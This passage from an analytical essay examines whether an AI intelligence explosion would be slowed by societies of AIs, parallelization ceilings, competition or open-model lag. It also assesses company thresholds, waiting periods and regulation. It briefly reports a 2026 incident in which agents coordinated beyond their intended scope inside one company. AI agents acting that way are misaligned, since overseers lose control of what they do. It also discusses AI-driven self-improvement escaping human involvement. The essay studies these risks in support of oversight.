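Under Byrnes's assumptions, compute would not usefully limit the speed of an intelligence explosion or the level it reaches. If one gaming chip were enough to train a human-level AI, a company with 100,000 larger chips could run at least 100,000 full-size experiments at once.

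## Checking whether capability depends on a society of AIs

The third claim in the argument from past trends is that capability grows across a society, so no single system can pull far ahead. Some people who say this mean that human ability comes mostly from accumulated culture, and that a machine can't leap ahead by itself any more than a clever person on a desert island could build a computer. Others mean that many firms will make and trade many AIs, and that competition will stop any one developer from gaining a decisive lead.

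### What chimpanzees lack

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human capability depends on culture. He describes an experiment in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees at judging space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning by watching someone else. Adults also do badly without the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They grew weaker while eating large amounts of nardoo, a local fern, apparently because they didn't know how the Yandruwandha made it safe to eat.

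Yudkowsky argues instead that the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies mostly in the brain's algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, our ancestors would have become human much sooner. But the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has shown that large brains need a lot of energy. Large primates already spend more than eight hours a day finding and eating food, so evolution may have been slow to enlarge the brain because our ancestors couldn't eat enough to support a bigger one.

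Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because an animal must first be able to absorb it. Chimpanzees raised by people are surrounded by human culture but never come close to a child's command of language. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether small changes, for example from 100,000 years of selection for accumulating culture, could have made chimpanzees much better at it. If so, an easy improvement was available that evolution hadn't selected for, as Christiano believes. AI companies that constantly look for useful improvements are less likely to miss one.

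Ngo thought it almost as likely that culture is of little use until a species is good at copying. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average, which is 10 generations at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A steady improvement in copying would then produce a sudden rise in accumulated knowledge, and AI could cross a similar threshold even if its developers overlooked nothing.

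AI developers may also overlook easy improvements. Ngo pointed out that most researchers gave up on neural networks for years after a critical book about them appeared in 1969. He was about 50% confident that evolution had missed an easy change, and only 30% confident that AI developers would avoid comparable mistakes. If Christiano's argument needs both, these estimates give it about a 15% chance of being right. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff, because he considered the analysis very speculative.

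The reassurance hardly depends on who is right about chimpanzees. Henrich may well be right that culture explains human success, but that success was abrupt by evolutionary standards, so his explanation gives no particular reason to expect gradual progress.

### An explosion that grows like a city

In March 2026 *Science* published a more ambitious version of the cultural argument, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all belong to a research team at Google, call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe,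 for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

They expect the next intelligence explosion to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. Intelligence would grow "like a city". They therefore want to build institutions for AI, modelled on courts and markets, in which some AI systems audit others. They worry that people who fear a single supermind will make policy against a technology that may never exist.

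Their most striking evidence is that a single reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, produces something like a debate between several viewpoints as it works through a problem. No one asked for these debates, and developers rewarded the models only for correct answers. When researchers amplified the debates, the models did better on hard problems.

But this evidence weakens the reassurance. If one model can contain a "society of thought", a single training run can produce a society that belongs to a single company. Evans and colleagues also don't estimate how fast the explosion they describe would be. Cities grow slowly because people have to move there and somebody has to build the houses, whereas an agent can copy itself in seconds if chips are available.

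Good's argument doesn't depend on a single machine improving itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that self-improvement can run through a network of AI agents, people and automated tests, as long as the improvements from one round help produce the next. It adds that more AI involvement in research doesn't prove that such a loop exists.

Many AIs also won't necessarily keep one another in check. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which many agents inside one company coordinated outside their intended scope. The institutions Evans and colleagues propose, or similar ones, might prevent this, but someone would have to build them before an intelligence explosion.

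### A society inside one company

A newborn knows none of its culture and needs twenty years to absorb a small part of it. In one training run, a language model takes in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person raised alone would invent very little because they would lack their culture's knowledge, but a new model has already absorbed such knowledge in training.

Copies of a model can also share what they learn, since one copy can write down a result and every other copy can read it within seconds. Developers can train the next model on the best of these results, so its copies know them from the start.

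Henrich argues that larger and better-connected groups accumulate more knowledge. One of his examples is Tasmania, which the rising sea cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making several kinds of tools, although archaeologists dispute whether they lost the skills or no longer needed them. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a lone genius could take over the world. But millions of AI copies working as researchers in a company would be a far larger and better-connected group than the Tasmanians, so if he is right, they could learn very quickly.

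The copies are probably less capable than this comparison suggests. Much of what people know never gets written down, such as how an experienced researcher senses that an experiment has gone wrong. A million people with different lives will also have more varied ideas than a million copies of one model.

### How many researchers can work at once

A large group makes faster progress than a small one only if its members can do different useful things at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but if two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing.

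In the usual growth equation, some research effort is duplicated, but enough researchers could still make progress at any speed. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

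He therefore caps useful research effort at a level that depends on how well current tools let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Researchers beyond the cap add nothing until somebody raises it. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents, for example, raises the cap.

The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace of progress rises tenfold in 17 months. Suppose we add a ceiling to this example that limits research from the start, and the first doubling of efficiency still takes 4.5 months.

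| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 17 months |
| 80% | 88% | 35 months |
| 65% | 100% | never |
| 40% | 126% | never |

If the ceiling doubles whenever efficiency does, the ceiling does not affect the acceleration. At 80% there is still an explosion, but it takes twice as long to begin. At 65% progress continues at a constant pace, and below that it slows down. Trammell describes the first three of these outcomes, but nobody has measured which one applies to AI research. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start repeating one another's work.

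AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can start with the same weights and knowledge of a project, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together. After that, increasing that number further would be a research problem like any other.

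Their similarity is also a weakness. Trammell guesses that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the copies would all have had the same biases. This is probably the best argument that capability needs a real society. But it may stop applying, as Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI teams whose members think more differently from one another than the members of human teams do.

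*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights have to come one after another, so adding agents doesn't help to produce them at all. This seems too strong. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth as many human researchers, which suggests that having more researchers does help, at least up to the present size of the field.

Even on the harsh view, an intelligence explosion is possible. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could have a year's worth of insights in under four days. It would still have to wait for experiments, because thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run without better algorithms or chips. Trammell treats these waits as a separate limit from coordination.

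Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, but he doubts that we can predict when from the usual estimates, because they leave out the ceiling.

### Hanson's competing firms

The second version of the reassurance is that AI may become very capable, but its capabilities will be spread across many owners. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson notes that large organisations already accomplish things far beyond any individual and could be called superintelligent in that sense. These organisations supply today's AIs, and he expects law and competition ("lawful capitalism") to push many suppliers to offer AIs that behave well and give customers what they want.

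Hanson had long doubted that one firm could escape this competition. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that kept improving its own tools until it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation as important as the arrival of animal brains or human brains.

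Companies that improve their own tools are common. Chipmakers use computers to design better chips, and none of them has taken over the world. Chan and colleagues accept the comparison but note that chip design software does only part of the job, whereas AI could take over a growing share of AI research and eventually all of it. Hanson's imaginary company therefore looks less absurd than it did in 2008, although an AI company would still have to turn better models into a lead that its rivals couldn't copy.

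In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira replies that a superintelligence could build a highly productive economy of its own and wouldn't need to compete in ours. That may be true once a superintelligence exists, but Hanson's argument is about the period before that, when rivals might still catch up.

### Four months at ten times the pace

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide some evidence of how quickly abilities spread. Epoch AI calculated that the best of them lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. When the open model had to score higher than the closed one, the lag was six months. The gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

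Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

The lag may be larger for the skills that matter most. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer delay for skills useful in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, although technical faults in how outside companies run the open models may exaggerate the difference. These figures all leave out unreleased models.

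The leading companies are closer to one another than to the open models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October, and Google's newest model had brought Google closer to the top than at any time since February. This is good evidence for Hanson's picture of competition at today's pace.

But a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if progress speeds up. Suppose open models are four months behind and the leader suddenly starts progressing ten times as fast. The table shows the leader's advantage in months of progress at today's pace.

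| Months since the leader sped up | If the others stay four months behind | If the others keep today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 40 | 112 |

The others would still reach each level four months after the leader, but by then the leader would be ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a four-month advantage means the leader's models can handle tasks about twice as long, and a 40-month advantage would mean tasks more than 2,000 times as long. The last figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a constant lag would do little to reassure a rival.

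For the leader's advantage to stay at four months of today's progress, the others would have to cut their lag to about 12 days. They might shorten it somewhat, because they would have AI researchers too and could learn from the leader's published work. But training runs take months, and a rival can't study a model that the leader keeps to itself. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start competing companies. A small laboratory that obtained the weights would still lack the chips to run millions of copies.

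If several leading companies automated their research at about the same time, perhaps none would gain a decisive lead. Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. But competition would give each company a reason to keep going, so it would not slow the explosion. Open models might also bring the same dangerous abilities to everyone else a few months later.

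A society of AIs would slow an intelligence explosion if its members had trouble working together, and Trammell's ceiling is a serious reason to think they might. Whether the explosion also spread to other companies would depend on how far behind they were when it began. If one company reached that point months before the rest, the society would consist mostly of copies of that company's AIs.

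## Setting limits for a training run

People who find past trends reassuring expect AI to keep improving at roughly the same pace as before. Some AI companies use that pace as a baseline, and have to take extra precautions if progress becomes several times faster.

### Twice the old pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes an alarm of this kind for automated AI research. In February 2026 it took the form of AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December. The company will now consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

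- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

For the earlier rate, Anthropic now uses the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research, as well as the rate it would expect without AI's help. It previously used the 2018–2024 average. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year.

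The April revision clarified that the threshold requires AI progress itself to double, not just researchers' productivity. The July revision covered the case where AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic won't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might well continue as before. That reasoning holds only while the two effects cancel out. If a chip shortage offset the speed-up for two years and then ended, progress would jump at a company that had come to depend on AI for its research but had never crossed its own threshold.

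Crossing the threshold doesn't stop a training run. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' aims, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends that all leading developers go further and make a strong case that nobody, including state-backed thieves and their own executives, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. But it won't commit to meeting this standard alone. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, for example if it has a clear lead over every competitor. Under its stricter 2024 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

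The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. High calls for stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Critical threshold therefore allows much greater acceleration than Anthropic's threshold does, but it triggers a stronger response.

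*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

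Anthropic's announcement may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That was almost four months before the announcement, long enough for time horizons to double at their recent rate. But the evidence is imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around METR's estimate of a doubled pace as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold.

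### How a yearly average delays the alarm

Suppose a company compares the last twelve months of progress with the old pace and sounds the alarm when the average has doubled. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, with λ − β = 0.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the pace after t months, relative to the start, is

pace = 19 / (19 − t)

The pace has doubled by month 9.5. But from month 12 onwards, the average over the previous twelve months is

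average pace = (19/12) × ln[(31 − t) / (19 − t)]

This doesn't reach 2 until month 14.3, when the current pace is already four times the starting pace. Less than three months later, the current pace is ten times the starting pace.

| Period averaged | Month when the average has doubled | Actual pace in that month | Months left until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (current pace) | 9.5 | 2 times | 7.6 |
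| 3 months | 10.9 | 2.4 times | 6.2 |
| 6 months | 12.2 | 2.8 times | 4.9 |
| 12 months | 14.3 | 4 times | 2.8 |

A shorter period gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. Anthropic's models have recently gained about three points on Epoch AI's index every three months, less than half the width of the uncertainty range for a single score.

METR's main public result also compares one year with earlier progress, so it doesn't establish the current pace. Progress at Anthropic may have run at twice the old rate all year, or it may have started near the old rate and ended far above twice that rate. The growth model assumes full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached, so the model's numbers don't apply directly, but any yearly average has this ambiguity.

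Anthropic can avoid the delay because its threshold also counts progress it expects. In November it issued a warning on that basis. But such warnings are no more reliable than the company's forecasts, which outsiders mostly can't see.

### What a stronger case for a run would contain

A developer that wants to show its next training run is safe could start by recording a forecast of the model's scores before the run, with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and giving a copy to an auditor. Researchers can already predict some abilities this way, but they can't yet predict the ability to design much better AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic shared forecasts of a future model's results with it, so recording such forecasts would take little extra work.

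Recorded forecasts show when people have been surprised. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher. Recorded forecasts also show whether a developer is overconfident. If its 90% ranges are well calibrated, about two of every 20 results should fall outside them, and six or more would do so by chance only about 1% of the time.

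The developer should also schedule tests according to how much capability has grown. In 2024 Anthropic tied its full assessments to a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) or six months' worth of post-training improvements. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis if a model is significantly more capable or risky than earlier ones. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency rises 2.6-fold in the first six months, but 39-fold in the six months before progress becomes ten times as fast. A company that tested twice a year could miss nearly all of the 39-fold rise. Testing after every fourfold gain would add two tests during that period.

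Measuring research automation directly would give an earlier warning than measuring the overall pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, if training compute grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't change, researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the required speedup may now be about ten times, because the easier ideas are already gone. So a company that measured how much AI speeds up its researchers would see a twofold or threefold gain well before the overall pace doubled.

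Asking employees is a poor way to measure this. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends a larger survey, more detailed answers and other evidence that would show a change earlier.

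These measurements help only if someone acts on them, so the developer needs a stopping rule. For example, it could commit to pausing the run if a test score exceeds the top of the forecast range, and to resuming only after an outside reviewer accepts an explanation for the score. The developer has to set the rule before a surprisingly good score tempts it to carry on.

Finally, the developer should state how likely it is to be wrong. A clean record can't support a very low number, since 300 safe runs are still compatible with a risk of 1% per run. A technical argument may support a lower one, but the argument may contain a mistake. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The total risk is then about 0.2%, or 21 times the calculated figure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg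 made this point in 2010 about safety calculations for particle accelerators, which rest on much better-understood science than AI does.

### What AI researchers think of the risk

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations. They asked whether AI would automate AI research, what path this would take, how companies would use such systems, and what governments should do. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

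This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 14% of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. The team found some invitees by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal recommendations. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. People can also call a risk severe and urgent without thinking it likely, so someone could rank an intelligence explosion first among AI risks and still give it a 5% chance.

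Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and sceptics replied that companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate.

Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves. If they are right, the public record of AI progress will become a worse guide to what AI can do.

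The participants were divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments. One, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people care about. Anthropic's repeated rewording of its threshold illustrates this problem. Another participant called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

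### Waiting periods and delays

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent a chain of AIs from each building its successor without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

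A waiting period sets a minimum time between one model and the next model it helps to build. A 60-day wait allows at most six such generations a year, however fast the AI works. This is a modest slowdown today, when training alone can take three months. It would matter much more if a generation otherwise took two weeks.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such waits would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model for superintelligence.

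| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even these figures may overstate the delays. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The estimates also rely on the same underlying model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm them.

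In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". On these estimates, a 60-day wait falls far short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop the car. Lifland, by contrast, regards 14 days as useful practice, and would like the legal wait to be longer than 90 days.

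Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pre-training run gains even less time. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's researchers and AI systems keep working during the six weeks, and the later run will benefit from what they discover.

But Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve its security and alignment, and a delay can do that without changing when superintelligence arrives. If six weeks were enough to make the weights much harder to steal, the run would be safer even if the model were just as capable. Anthropic could show this by publishing what it fixed and what findings would have led it to wait longer.

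### Reporting duties and limits on growth

Chan and colleagues would start by requiring companies to report on their automated research. Existing laws either don't properly cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. Under their proposal, governments and auditors would receive three kinds of information:

- evidence about how likely an intelligence explosion is, such as how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI workers
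- signs that one has begun, such as the share of research AI does and the rate at which algorithms improve
- information about control, such as who decides to use a new model more widely inside the company and what has gone wrong so far

This would supply much of the data that earlier estimates of r and the elasticity of substitution lacked. It would also reduce reliance on a company's goodwill. METR could study Anthropic only because the company gave it access. A regulator could demand the same access and receive sensitive details in confidence.

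Reports alone don't slow AI development, so Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Such limits address the danger more directly than a waiting period but are harder to enforce. Because AI capability has no natural unit, a company could meet a limit on one test while its models improved rapidly at something else. Governments would also have to require companies to test models during training and stop when a model reached the limit.

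The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the compute that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. But if better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips, a fixed limit would become looser every year.

### Lost benefits, rivals and abuse of power

Any delay in AI progress means that some people die who would otherwise have lived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

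But a catastrophe would destroy the benefits too. Suppose advanced AI would bring steady benefits for 50 years. A two-month delay loses one three-hundredth of them, so by this measure it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about a third of a percentage point. The calculation ignores that the people who lose out from the delay may not be the ones who benefit from it. Whether the delay lowers the risk at all depends on what developers do with the time.

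Rivals are a harder problem. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A law would deal with competition between American companies, but not with competition from China.

If postponing a training run by six weeks sets Anthropic back by only a few days of progress, competitors gain only a few days. The objection that delays help rivals is stronger against delays long enough to matter. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Chan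 and colleagues suggest starting now to prepare ways to verify such an agreement, since there may be no time to develop them once an intelligence explosion has begun.

Governments could also misuse the power to stop a training run. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that enforcing red lines would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training, but only through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions whatever the process, because the science of measuring AI risk is still poor, but he prefers this to letting companies judge the risks of their own products.

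A waiting period that applied equally to every company would leave officials less room for favouritism than case-by-case bans, although someone would still have to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Doing nothing also has political risks. Chan and colleagues point out that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, and a company or government that controlled an intelligence explosion might gain that ability.
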